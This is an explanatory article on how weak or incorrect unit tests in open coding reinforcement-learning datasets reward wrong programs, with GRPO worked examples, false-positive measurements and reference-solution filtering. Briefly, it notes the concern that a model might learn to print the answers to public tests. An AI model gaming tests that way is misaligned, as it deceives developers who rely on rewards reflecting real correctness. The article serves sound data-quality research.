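# Filtering Coding Problems with Weak Unit Tests from Open Reasoning RL Datasets

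## How unit tests become rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. For programming problems, the scores usually come from unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should print. Most open training sets take their problems and tests from programming contests on sites such as Codeforces, where a server runs competitors' programs on hidden tests. The public copies of those tests are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so training can reward a faulty program or fail to reward a correct one. Several open projects have tried to remove or repair the affected problems before training.

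Five projects from 2025 documented their data in some detail. *DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the Agentica team and the company Together AI, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 coding problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, trained two models first on mathematics alone and then on 8,520 coding problems. Skywork AI also trained its Skywork-OR1 models on both subjects, and released the training data and code (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*). Code-R1 (Liu and Zhang, 2025) is a smaller project with 12,000 problems and a 7-billion-parameter model. Open-R1 is Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The project's *Open R1* (2025) update describes a set of more than 10,000 Codeforces problems, but the OlympicCoder models in that update learned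 by imitating R1's solutions, not by reinforcement learning.

### From a program to a 0 or a 1

In each training step, the system takes a batch of problems and samples a group of answers to each one, called rollouts, from the current model. Chen and colleagues drew 8 or 16 rollouts per problem. A rollout is mostly reasoning in prose, so the system extracts the block of code at the end. It runs this code on each test's input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or hostile program can do no harm, and compares the printed output with the expected output. All the pairs of inputs and expected outputs for a problem make up its test suite.

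The program earns 1 if it passes every test within the time limit, and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues gave no partial credit, such as K/N for a program that passes K of N tests, because they feared that a model would learn to print the answers to the public tests or solve only the simple cases. But under this rule, a correct program earns 0 if even one of a hundred tests has a wrong expected output.

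Running the tests is slow. Chen and colleagues needed about 552 seconds to check 1,024 programs with 64 parallel workers, against about 4 seconds for 1,024 mathematics answers. DeepCoder used batches of 1,024 problems and ran the tests in more than 100 parallel sandboxes. Some of its problems had hundreds of tests, so Luo and colleagues ran at most the 15 with the longest inputs for each problem and allowed 6 to 12 seconds per test. Length is a rough proxy for difficulty, and this selection can drop short but awkward inputs, such as a single zero. The reward may therefore depend on fewer tests than the dataset contains.

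The sandbox can also introduce errors. Liu and Zhang tried several sandboxes and found that some timed out under heavy load or hit operating system limits, in which case the verdict doesn't reflect whether the program is correct. They advise checking the data and the sandbox together before training.

### How the group turns rewards into updates

A reward of 1 means little until the algorithm knows what to expect on that problem. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to supply the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second model and uses the average reward of the group. The advantage of rollout *i* is

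$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r* is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group. Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely next time and a negative value makes them less likely, so the update carries no information about which line of a program was good or bad. AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1 both used this formula with rewards of 0 and 1, and it remains in use: *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets it out in the same form.

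Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for a problem, of which two are right, five are wrong and fail the tests, and one is wrong but passes every test. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The wrong program that passed gets the same advantage as the two right ones, so training reinforces it just as strongly.

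Better tests would have given a different update. With only the two right programs passing, the mean falls to 0.25, the right programs get +1.73 and all six wrong ones get −0.58. One bad verdict therefore turns a push away from a wrong program into a push toward it, and it also takes about a quarter off the push toward the right ones. (These figures use the population standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) mentions that the estimate depends on the convention; with the sample standard deviation the first pair becomes +1.21 and −0.72, and the wrong program still gets as much as the right ones.)

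The effect per rollout is largest on problems that the model cannot yet solve. If all eight programs are wrong but one passes, that program gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, and no other program gets a positive advantage. This is an example of a general bias. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on problems where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

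When all eight rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from them. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups". The training method in *DAPO* (2025) discards them and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. He and colleagues also left them out of their batches, because a group whose advantages are all 0 can still affect other terms of the training objective and make training less stable.

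A defective test suite is therefore not always harmful. If the tests are so loose that every rollout passes, or contain an error that makes every rollout fail, the group provides no learning signal and only computing time is wasted. A defect does harm when it causes some rollouts in a group to pass and others to fail, because the algorithm then treats the effect of the defect as a difference in quality.

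### Weak tests and incorrect tests

Suppose a problem asks for a program that reads a line of integers and prints the largest. The test suite has two tests: `3 8 5` with the expected output `8`, and `7 2` with the expected output `7`. A correct program passes both, but so does a program that starts with 0 as the maximum and replaces it whenever it reads a larger number. That program is wrong because it prints 0 for `-4 -2`, but the tests miss the error because neither uses a list of only negative numbers. A test suite is weak if some wrong programs pass it. A wrong program that passes and receives the reward is a false positive.

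Suppose somebody notices the gap and adds `-4 -2` as a third test, but gets the expected output by running the faulty program and records `0`. The correct program prints −2 and fails. The suite now has incorrect tests, meaning that some correct programs fail it, and the correct program is a false negative. The faulty program still passes, so it gets the reward that the correct program should have received. If the expected output had been a random misprint, such as −3, both programs would have failed and the group would probably have given no training signal.

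A test can also be incorrect when its expected output is right, because some problems have more than one right answer. If the task is to print the position of the largest number, the input `7 7 2` has two right answers, 1 and 2. Contest sites handle such problems with a special judge, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable instead of comparing it with one stored answer. A dataset that stores only the answer 1 will fail a correct program that prints 2. In the earlier group of eight, with just two correct programs, if one printed 1 and the other printed 2, the first would receive +2.65 and the second −0.38, the same penalty as the six wrong ones.

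Contest problems limit time and memory, so a program that gives right answers can still fail because it is too slow. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, call such a program a "slow positive" when a dataset's tests accept it. Tests with small inputs rarely catch slow positives, because nearly any algorithm finishes quickly on ten numbers.

Fixing one of these defects can worsen the other. Adding tests can strengthen a weak suite, but each added test might have a wrong expected output, and under the all-or-nothing rule a single wrong output makes a correct solution fail.

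### Where the public problems and tests come from

Three datasets supply much of the raw material. The oldest is APPS, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) built as a benchmark in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. They collected 10,000 problems from Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, and split them evenly into a training set and a test set. APPS has 131,777 tests in total. The test set averages 21.2 per problem, though some of its problems have only two. That leaves an average of only about 5 per problem for the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed there were no false negatives because the tests came from sites with many users. That argument is fair for the sites, but weaker for a dataset that has copied, parsed and reformatted their tests and runs them with its own checking code.

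CodeContests came a year later, as training and evaluation data for DeepMind's AlphaCode system. Li, Choi and colleagues scraped Codeforces and added two existing public collections, Description2Code and CodeNet, to the training set. Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters (Hugging Face puts the cap nearer 500), so they could collect only some of the official tests, which the site uses to judge submissions. The missing tests include the large inputs that expose slow programs. The same limit affects every dataset copied from the site.

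Li, Choi and colleagues generated additional tests by altering existing inputs, such as by randomly raising or lowering an integer or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 printed the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. For the validation and test sets, they also dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same output, so that a program that always prints "YES" could not pass. They did not apply this filter to the training set, which is the part that reinforcement learning uses. CodeContests also includes incorrect human submissions, which can be used to check whether the tests reject incorrect programs.

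*TACO* (Li, Fu et al., 2023) is the largest of the three datasets, with 25,443 training problems and 1,000 test problems. It combines problems crawled from CodeChef, Codeforces, HackerRank and GeeksforGeeks with APPS, CodeContests and Description2Code. Only 29.5% of the problems are newly crawled. Roughly 70% come from APPS and CodeContests, with 24.3% in APPS alone, 32.7% in CodeContests alone and 13.4% in both.

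Li, Fu and colleagues found that most APPS problems had only the one or two sets of tests printed in the problem description, so they asked GPT-4 to write more inputs. As in CodeContests, they took the outputs from 30 correct programs, which had to agree. They also ran the collected solutions against the tests and discarded those that failed. According to their table of processing steps, however, they did this only for the newly crawled problems, and not for those from APPS, CodeContests and Description2Code, so errors in the inherited tests could have remained. In June 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced in its *TACO* repository that it had fixed several bugs in the code that runs the APPS tests and revised the test set.

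The same repository has a table comparing the datasets by tests per problem. Its averages, about 21, 204 and 202, describe the problems set aside for evaluation, but training problems have far fewer tests.

| Dataset | Problems (training / validation / test) | Tests per problem in TACO's comparison table | Tests per training problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 5,000 / none / 5,000 | 20.99 | about 5 |
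| CodeContests | 13,328 / 117 / 165 | 203.7 | about 96 |
| TACO | 25,443 / none / 1,000 | 202.3 | 51.6 |

The average of 51.6 tests per problem is hard to reconcile with TACO's stated procedure, which was to keep generating tests until a problem had at least 200. Most of the training problems went through that procedure only in part, if at all. Li, Choi and colleagues also point out that some problems have far fewer tests than the mean, and that many tests may check much the same case. They estimate that a large share of the programs that passed the tests for APPS evaluation problems were wrong.

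Because the datasets overlap heavily, a defect in one tends to appear in the others. DeepCoder took 7,500 of its problems from a verified subset of TACO, and Code-R1 took 10,000 of its 12,000 directly from TACO. A faulty test that entered APPS in 2021 could therefore reach the starting pools of both projects through TACO four years later.

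## How often wrong programs pass the public tests

Published figures for how often wrong programs pass the tests range from under 2% to more than 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between test suites, but much of it arises because papers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities and test programs written by very different authors.

### Two quantities with the same name

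A paper may use "false positive rate" to mean either the share of passing programs that are wrong or the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong. All the right programs pass the tests, and so do 150 of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the passing programs are wrong (150 of 250), but only about 17% of the wrong programs pass (150 of 900).

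Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, so the 60% is 1 minus the precision. Statisticians call the 60% the false discovery rate and keep "false positive rate" for the 17%. Several recent papers report the complement of the 17%, a true negative rate of 83%. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, defines this rate as the share of incorrect solutions that the tests reject.

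Now suppose a stronger model tries the same problems and writes 600 right programs and 400 wrong ones. If the tests still let through one wrong program in six, about 67 wrong programs pass alongside the 600 right ones. The share of wrong programs that pass is still 17%, but the share of passing programs that are wrong has dropped from 60% to 10%. In general, if a fraction *p* of the programs is right, and the tests pass a fraction *r* of the right programs and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, then

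$$1 - \text{precision} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,r}$$

When *p* is close to 0, the result is close to 1 unless *f* is also tiny. So on problems that a model almost never solves, most rewards can go to wrong programs even if the tests catch most mistakes. GRPO also gives a lone passing program its largest advantage on these problems.

The share of passing programs that are wrong matters more for training, because those wrong programs get the reward. When comparing test suites, it is better to use the share of wrong programs that pass, because the number of correct programs doesn't affect it. That share still depends on the kinds of mistakes in the programs. For example, tests with small inputs may catch every wrong formula but miss every slow algorithm, so they will look better on a set with few slow programs.

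### Where the 60% for APPS comes from

The best-known figure is that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. It comes from the AlphaCode paper, where Li, Choi and colleagues based it on 50 programs they examined by hand. Li, Fu and colleagues quoted it when they built TACO, and He, Choi and colleagues (2025) quoted it in *HARDTESTS*.

They randomly picked 50 APPS problems for which at least one of 10,000 samples from their 1-billion-parameter model had passed the tests, and checked one passing solution to each. They did the same for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, with 200 samples per problem, and for CodeContests with 1,000,000. They checked CodeContests twice, before and after they improved its tests.

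| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Passing programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, scraped tests only | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

Each row covers 50 programs, so 60% is 30 programs and 4% is two. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 72% for APPS and about 1% to 13% for the final CodeContests. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the samples are too small to estimate either rate to the nearest percent.

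The 60% figure also depends on how the problems were chosen. A problem could enter the sample only if some program had passed its tests. With 10,000 attempts from a small model, a problem with two weak tests is much more likely to qualify than a hard problem with good ones. The figure therefore describes the apparent successes of a weak model that had very many tries, not the share of APPS problems with weak tests. A stronger model with eight tries per problem would probably get a lower figure. Li, Choi and colleagues note that their comparison between datasets, if anything, understates how often wrong programs pass the tests in APPS and HumanEval, because they drew fewer samples for those two and the problems are easier.

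The drop from 62% to 4% for CodeContests reflects both the generated tests and the filter against thin test suites. That filter was applied to the validation problems in this check but not to the training problems, so the 4% is little evidence of the rate in the training problems, which are the ones reinforcement learning uses. Li, Fu and colleagues still took the table as evidence that more than 200 tests per problem bring the rate down to about 4%, and chose their target for TACO on that basis.

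The last column is headed "FP or Slow Rate" in the AlphaCode table, so the 46% for CodeContests includes the 4% of programs that give wrong answers. About 42%, or 21 of the 50 programs, were right but too slow. He, Choi and colleagues misread the column when they write that 46% of the programs passing the CodeContests tests are semantically correct but too inefficient. Either way, nearly half of the passing programs should have failed by the rules of the contest. Anyone who quotes the 4% as the error rate of CodeContests is ignoring slow programs.

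### Official verdicts on model-written programs

He, Choi and colleagues made a much larger measurement to evaluate their own dataset, HardTests, for which GPT-4o wrote programs that generate test inputs. They compared its tests with those of TACO and CodeContests on 653 problems from the contest site AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces. For each problem they sampled ten programs from each of three models: the 7-billion and 14-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, and GPT-4o. This gave them 19,590 programs for AtCoder and 18,000 for Codeforces. They also used ten human submissions for each Codeforces problem.

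He, Choi and colleagues used official verdicts to decide whether each program was correct. AtCoder used to publish its tests, so they ran the programs on an archived copy. Codeforces keeps its tests private, so they submitted model-written programs to the site. The human-written programs came from a public collection of 690,000 submissions that already includes the verdicts. Because the sites enforce time limits, a correct program that runs too slowly counts as wrong throughout.

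The difficulty labels come from Luogu, a Chinese site that grades problems from 1 (beginner) to 7 (national competitions). The tables use the figures in the revised paper, *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026). These differ slightly from the 2025 preprint's figures for the hardest AtCoder problems. Each cell gives precision, then recall (the share of correct programs that pass), rounded to whole percents.

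AtCoder:

| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | TACO | 99 / 77 | 90 / 63 | 69 / 82 | 26 / 87 |
| | CodeContests method | 95 / 94 | 64 / 68 | 53 / 77 | 14 / 100 |
| | HardTests | 98 / 99 | 98 / 98 | 87 / 88 | 58 / 93 |
| Qwen 14B | TACO | 100 / 78 | 93 / 69 | 80 / 73 | 44 / 76 |
| | CodeContests method | 95 / 94 | 71 / 70 | 67 / 81 | 29 / 98 |
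| | HardTests | 98 / 99 | 97 / 96 | 93 / 97 | 70 / 96 |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 100 / 73 | 100 / 67 | 93 / 74 | 64 / 72 |
| | CodeContests method | 100 / 94 | 94 / 78 | 86 / 80 | 57 / 89 |
| | HardTests | 100 / 99 | 100 / 97 | 96 / 98 | 84 / 98 |

Codeforces:

| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | TACO | 90 / 86 | 71 / 93 | 31 / 39 | 10 / 100 |
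| | CodeContests | 86 / 89 | 64 / 98 | 24 / 48 | 7 / 100 |
| | HardTests | 88 / 95 | 93 / 99 | 48 / 56 | 50 / 100 |
| Qwen 14B | TACO | 81 / 87 | 84 / 81 | 54 / 74 | 26 / 100 |
| | CodeContests | 80 / 96 | 79 / 86 | 46 / 92 | 19 / 100 |
| | HardTests | 83 / 99 | 88 / 100 | 67 / 80 | 47 / 91 |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 100 / 80 | 96 / 82 | 90 / 75 | 63 / 78 |
| | CodeContests | 99 / 95 | 95 / 90 | 87 / 87 | 58 / 94 |
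| | HardTests | 99 / 98 | 96 / 99 | 93 / 89 | 80 / 94 |
| Humans | TACO | 96 / 89 | 91 / 82 | 76 / 79 | 62 / 74 |
| | CodeContests | 94 / 90 | 87 / 90 | 73 / 85 | 57 / 80 |
| | HardTests | 93 / 94 | 85 / 95 | 74 / 94 | 64 / 89 |

On the easiest problems, few passing programs are wrong, whichever tests are used. Precision falls steeply as difficulty rises, and fastest for the weakest model. Level 4 is only the middle of Luogu's scale, and reinforcement learning needs problems that the model sometimes fails, so the right-hand columns are more relevant to training than the averages.

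The 2025 preprint puts TACO's false positive rate at more than 90% on difficult problems. This corresponds to one cell of the Codeforces table, for the 7B model at level 4, where the unrounded precision is 9.82%, so 90.18% of the passing programs were wrong. The 7B model rarely solved these problems. The precisions for all three suites are consistent with only 27 correct programs, among 275 that passed TACO's tests. On the same problems, 37% of GPT-4o's passing programs were wrong, as were 38% of the passing human submissions at that level. The 90% is therefore a real risk for anyone training a small model on hard problems, but it doesn't mean that TACO's tests accept 90% of wrong programs.

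HardTests has the highest precision in most rows for model-written programs, sometimes by a wide margin. It has no such advantage for human submissions, where its precision at levels 1 to 3 is slightly below TACO's. He, Choi and colleagues offer as an explanation that 30.0% of the wrong programs by the three models failed because they ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs. HardTests adds large inputs, which help most where slow programs are common.

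Some tests also reject correct programs, which lowers their recall. On level 1 AtCoder problems, TACO's tests reject between 22% and 27% of correct programs. One of these problems asks for *T* divided by *X* with an error of at most 0.001, but a correct program that prints ten decimal places fails because TACO compares the output with its stored answer character by character.

The tables do not measure the datasets exactly as people download them. He, Choi and colleagues removed official tests from the other suites before comparing them. From CodeContests they kept only the generated tests, because the scraped ones are among the official tests used to judge whether a program is correct. From TACO they removed the official tests they found for some problems. CodeContests has almost no AtCoder problems, so they generated tests for those themselves using its published method. The precisions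 therefore describe only the synthetic part of each suite, which in the CodeContests training set is about 79 of the 96 tests per problem. The complete suites are probably somewhat better than the tables suggest, mainly at catching wrong answers on small inputs, because the scraped tests are short.

Another weakness of the Codeforces figures is that they make all the suites look worse than they are, unless He, Choi and colleagues reweighted the outcomes. To save submissions, they submitted only 5% of the programs on which the three suites agreed but 50% of those on which the suites disagreed, and then combined the outcomes. Suppose all three suites pass 1,000 correct programs, and TACO alone also passes 100 wrong ones. TACO's precision is 91%, but the submitted sample has 50 programs of each kind, which gives a precision of 50%. The AtCoder table doesn't have this problem, and it shows the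 same decline with difficulty.

### Why random tests miss slow algorithms

A slow program fails a test only if the input is large and has the structure that makes the program slow. He, Choi and colleagues give the example of a tree algorithm whose running time grows as *n* times *d*, where *n* is the number of nodes and *d* is the tree's depth. One such algorithm walks from every node up to the root. In a randomly generated tree, the expected depth grows only as the logarithm of *n*. With 100,000 nodes, a typical walk takes about a dozen steps, so the program takes roughly a million in total. But if the tree is a chain, in which every node except the last has exactly one child, the depth equals *n* and the same program needs about 5 billion steps.

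A generator that draws trees at random will practically never produce a chain of that length, even if it draws more trees or makes them somewhat larger. Someone has to think of the chain, as contest problem setters do.

Two programs from the same paper show the effects of input size and input structure separately. An AtCoder problem asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. The right solution uses an algebraic shortcut and reads the list once. Qwen 7B wrote a double loop, which needs about 20 billion multiplications at the maximum size. It passed TACO's tests because their lists are short, but any long random list was enough to show that it was too slow.

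In the other problem, up to 100,000 squares of different heights stand in a row, and the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. Qwen 14B wrote a program that tries every starting square and walks from it as far as possible. On random heights each walk ends almost at once, so the program is fast even at the maximum size, and it passed both the small and large random tests. It timed out on a row of steadily falling heights, where every walk runs to the end of the row and the walks take about 5 billion steps in total.

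Both effects appear when He, Choi and colleagues add their inputs in stages. For the 7B model on the hardest AtCoder problems, small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly gave a precision of 10%. Adding random inputs from generator programs raised it to 56%, and adding inputs designed to defeat particular bad solutions raised it only to 58%. On level 2 Codeforces problems, the designed inputs gave the larger gain. The random inputs raised precision from 35% to 41%, and the designed ones then raised it to 93%.

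The methods behind the older datasets are poorly suited to generating inputs that are large or valid. TACO asked GPT-4 to write inputs directly, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeContests+* that a language model cannot print a graph with a million vertices. CodeContests randomly edited short inputs, and these edits also break problem constraints. If an input has to be a tree, for example, changing one number in the list of edges can easily create a cycle. Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the generated tests in CodeContests satisfy the constraints of their problems.

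A program that is too slow can pass tests that run every line of its code if none of them triggers its worst case. Almost any pair of numbers runs every line of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, but only special pairs, such as consecutive Fibonacci numbers, make it take its maximum number of steps. He, Choi and colleagues compared HardTests with SymPrompt, a method that asks a model for inputs that reach as many paths through the code as possible. Of 163 programs by GPT-4o, 36 were too slow. SymPrompt's tests covered 82% of the lines of code but made none of the brute-force programs time out, while HardTests caught all 36. On one tree problem, however, the large inputs in HardTests also made a correct program time out.

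The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. When He, Choi and colleagues deleted 60% of the official tests for 500 AtCoder problems, precision fell by only 0.63%, which suggests that most official tests repeat what others check. *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, found that using more of the available tests lowered every model's score, and interpreted this as evidence that small suites produce false positives. They probably do, but incorrect tests would also lower the scores.

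### Newer measurements

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison since HardTests, measuring the share of wrong human-written programs that pass each dataset's tests. It covers 7,538 problems that appear in all the older datasets, with 26 human submissions per problem, half right and half wrong. The researchers judged all 195,988 programs with each dataset's tests and compared the results with the official verdicts. AutoCode is also the name of their own system for generating tests. The first two columns of figures below are from the paper, and the last two are calculated from those rates with the formula above.

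| Tests | Wrong programs that pass | Right programs that fail | Passing programs that are wrong, if half of all programs are right | The same, if 5% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 13% | 73% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 11% | 70% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 14% | 75% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 14% | 76% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 4% | 45% |

TACO's tests reject almost nine in ten wrong programs here, but if a model solved only one problem in twenty, three quarters of the programs that pass would still be wrong. An 11.5% rate and a 90% rate can therefore both be true of the same dataset.

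HardTests does worst in the column for wrong programs that pass, which is consistent with its own paper. Zhou and colleagues used only programs written by humans, and on those He, Choi and colleagues had also found HardTests slightly less precise than TACO on average (79% against 81%). The comparison doesn't test the HardTests paper's claim that its tests are better at catching the slow programs that models write.

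CodeContests passes the smallest share of wrong programs among the four older suites only because its tests reject so many programs, including correct ones. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 CodeContests problems and found more than 4,000 problems where the tests rejected at least 90% of the right programs and at least 90% of the wrong ones. They attribute this to invalid inputs and the lack of special judges. On average, 7.7% of wrong programs pass, but if about 40% of the problems reject nearly everything, the rate on the rest is around 13%. In GRPO, the broken problems mostly produce groups with no signal, so 13% is the better guide to how often wrong programs pass on the problems that affect training.

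*CodeContests-O* (2026) reports a true negative rate of 81.52% for the original CodeContests, so 18.5% of wrong programs pass. That is more than twice the rate in Zhou and colleagues' table for nominally the same dataset, so even this measure depends heavily on which problems and submissions are sampled. The new tests in CodeContests-O reduce the share of wrong programs that pass to 9.1%.

Zhou and colleagues built a separate benchmark of programs by recent models, with 720 recent Codeforces problems and 33 programs for each. A quarter of the programs were correct. AutoCode's tests accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones, so about 4% of the passing programs were wrong. Zhou and colleagues couldn't run the older methods on these problems because the code for generating the tests wasn't public. Leaving out the inputs designed to cause timeouts raised the 1.3%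 only to 1.4%, within the margin of error, evidently because other inputs caught most of the slow programs.

Curated benchmarks have the same weakness in a milder form. LiveCodeBench collects recent contest problems to evaluate models, and several of the training projects report their results on it. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gave models LiveCodeBench programs with a bug to repair, then rechecked the 216 repaired programs that passed the tests but differed from the original solution. Only four (1.85%) were wrong. Both figures are shares of passing programs on tests from the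 same benchmark, but a model repairing a nearly finished program has far fewer ways to go wrong than one writing from scratch.

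## Running the reference solution to find incorrect tests

Incorrect tests are easier to find than weak ones because most contest datasets include reference solutions, which are supposed to be correct. A correct program that fails is enough to show that a test suite is incorrect, while showing that it is weak requires a wrong program that passes. Many open projects therefore run the reference solutions on the tests before training and drop the problems where they fail.

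### The check step by step

For each problem, a script first converts the tests to a common format, since some check what a program prints for a given text input and others check the value a function returns. The script then runs a reference solution on every input, ideally in the same sandbox and under the same limits as in training, and compares each output with the stored one. It removes the problem if any output differs or any run crashes or times out.

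Luo and colleagues automated this check for DeepCoder and applied it to all three of their sources, including two that other people had already verified. They required the official solution to pass every test, although the reward uses only the 15 tests with the longest inputs, so a wrong expected output in a test with a short input can remove a problem even if training would never have used that test. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains on the filtered DeepCoder dataset and describes the same check.

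For Skywork-OR1, He, Liu and colleagues first discarded problems with empty, incomplete or corrupted tests, then required the original solution to each remaining problem to pass all its tests. The first step matters because any program passes an empty test suite, so the second step alone would keep the problem, and training would reward whatever the model wrote.

Liu and Zhang considered the tests for Code-R1's 2,000 LeetCode problems generally reliable. The other 10,000 problems are a verified selection from TACO, and the project includes a script that users can run to revalidate the data on their own machines.

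Before these projects, the Hugging Face user likaixin had published *TACO-verified*, a training set of about 12,900 problems, roughly half of TACO, last updated in November 2024. DeepCoder's TACO problems come from this set. Luo and colleagues list it as verified without describing how likaixin checked the solutions, but they also ran their own check. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also includes problems from TACO-verified in its GURU dataset, and discards any example whose reference solution fails, allowing each program 30 seconds and 10 GB of memory. Repeating even a careful check makes sense because a solution that passes on one machine can fail on another.

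### One passing solution or all of them

A problem can come with dozens of solutions, and some may be wrong, especially in the part of TACO that its makers took from older datasets without running the solutions.

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025), which trains a model to write tests for its own programs, ran only the first available solution to each TACO problem. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) was more lenient and kept a problem if at least one of its solutions passed every test, but this still removed about a fifth of the problems that had reached that step. DeepCoder and Skywork-OR1 refer to "official" and "original" solutions, which doesn't make clear whether they keep a problem when only some of its solutions pass.

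The choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose a problem has five solutions and correct tests, but each solution has an independent 10% chance of failing because it is wrong or too slow. Now suppose instead that one expected output is wrong, and that each solution has a 10% chance of containing exactly the mistake that reproduces it. The chance of keeping the problem is then:

| Rule | Correct tests | One wrong expected output |
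|---|---|---|
| The first solution must pass | 90% | 10% |
| At least one must pass | more than 99.99% | 41% |
| All five must pass | 59% | about 0.001% |

Keeping a problem if any of its reference solutions passes the tests retains almost every sound problem, but it also raises the chance that a faulty solution will match a wrong expected output. Requiring every solution to pass lets fewer incorrect tests through but discards many good problems, especially popular ones with many solutions. Contestants' mistakes aren't independent, since many people make the same ones, but this doesn't change the direction of either effect.

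A wrong reference solution does further damage if the project reuses it after filtering. Jin and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, train a model to write tests and reward a test when its expected output matches the reference solution's output. If a wrong reference passed the filter because its test suite was weak, the model learns to reproduce the reference's mistakes.

Another option is to check the solutions one by one. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a dataset built by rerunning the supposedly correct solutions, removing those that failed, and keeping each problem that had at least one left. The final pool has 1,302 problems and 176,249 verified solutions, or about 135 per problem. With that many, a project can see whether a test rejects one unusual program or nearly all of them.

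If the reference solution fails one test out of a hundred, deleting only that test avoids dropping the whole problem, but it assumes that the reference is right. If the reference is wrong, the deletion removes the test that exposed the error and weakens the suite. Running a second, independent solution is the obvious way to tell whether the test or the reference is wrong.

Datasets written by language models have no contest solution to run. For KodCode, GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests, which were then checked against each other. A misreading of the problem can easily end up in both and pass this check. *CodeScaler* also describes a stricter procedure, in which QwQ-32B writes 16 solutions per problem and runs them on at least 50 inputs. The outputs count as correct only if a majority of the solutions agree on every input. This protects against occasional mistakes, but not against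 one that the model makes most of the time.

### Faults in the tests, the prompt and the sandbox

Liu and Zhang name three sources of noise in the rewards: wrong tests, problems that cannot be solved from the prompt, and differences between execution environments. Running the reference solution helps find wrong tests and environment differences, but it does little to find problems that cannot be solved from the prompt.

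Running the reference solution exposes a wrong expected output if the reference prints the right one. In the earlier example of printing the largest number, a correct reference fails the test with the wrong expected output, `0`, so the check removes the problem. But if the faulty program that produced the `0` is also the reference, the problem passes. Whenever a dataset's expected outputs come from its own reference solution, the check mostly confirms that the program gives the same answer twice.

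Parsing errors are easier to catch. If a conversion script loses a line break or passes a list to a function as a string, a correct solution will usually crash or print the wrong output. It will usually also fail on truncated tests and on interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with the judge and a fixed input file is not enough. Xu and colleagues give this kind of input as one reason for running the solutions.

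Running the reference solution can't detect a missing image. The solution doesn't take the problem statement as input, so it passes even if the diagram that explains the task is missing. Jin and colleagues therefore removed problems tagged as containing images or interaction in a separate step, before they ran any code. Running the reference solution detects only some missing code templates. If the sandbox lacks a class that the solution needs, the solution fails. But if only the prompt lacks the required function name, the solution passes and the model has to guess the name, so these problems mostly waste computing time.

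A correct solution can fail correct tests because the sandbox differs from the original judge. The solution may need an older version of Python, a library that isn't installed, or more time than the sandbox allows. Dropping the problem loses good data, but keeping it without fixing the sandbox could be worse, because the model's correct programs might fail for the same reason.

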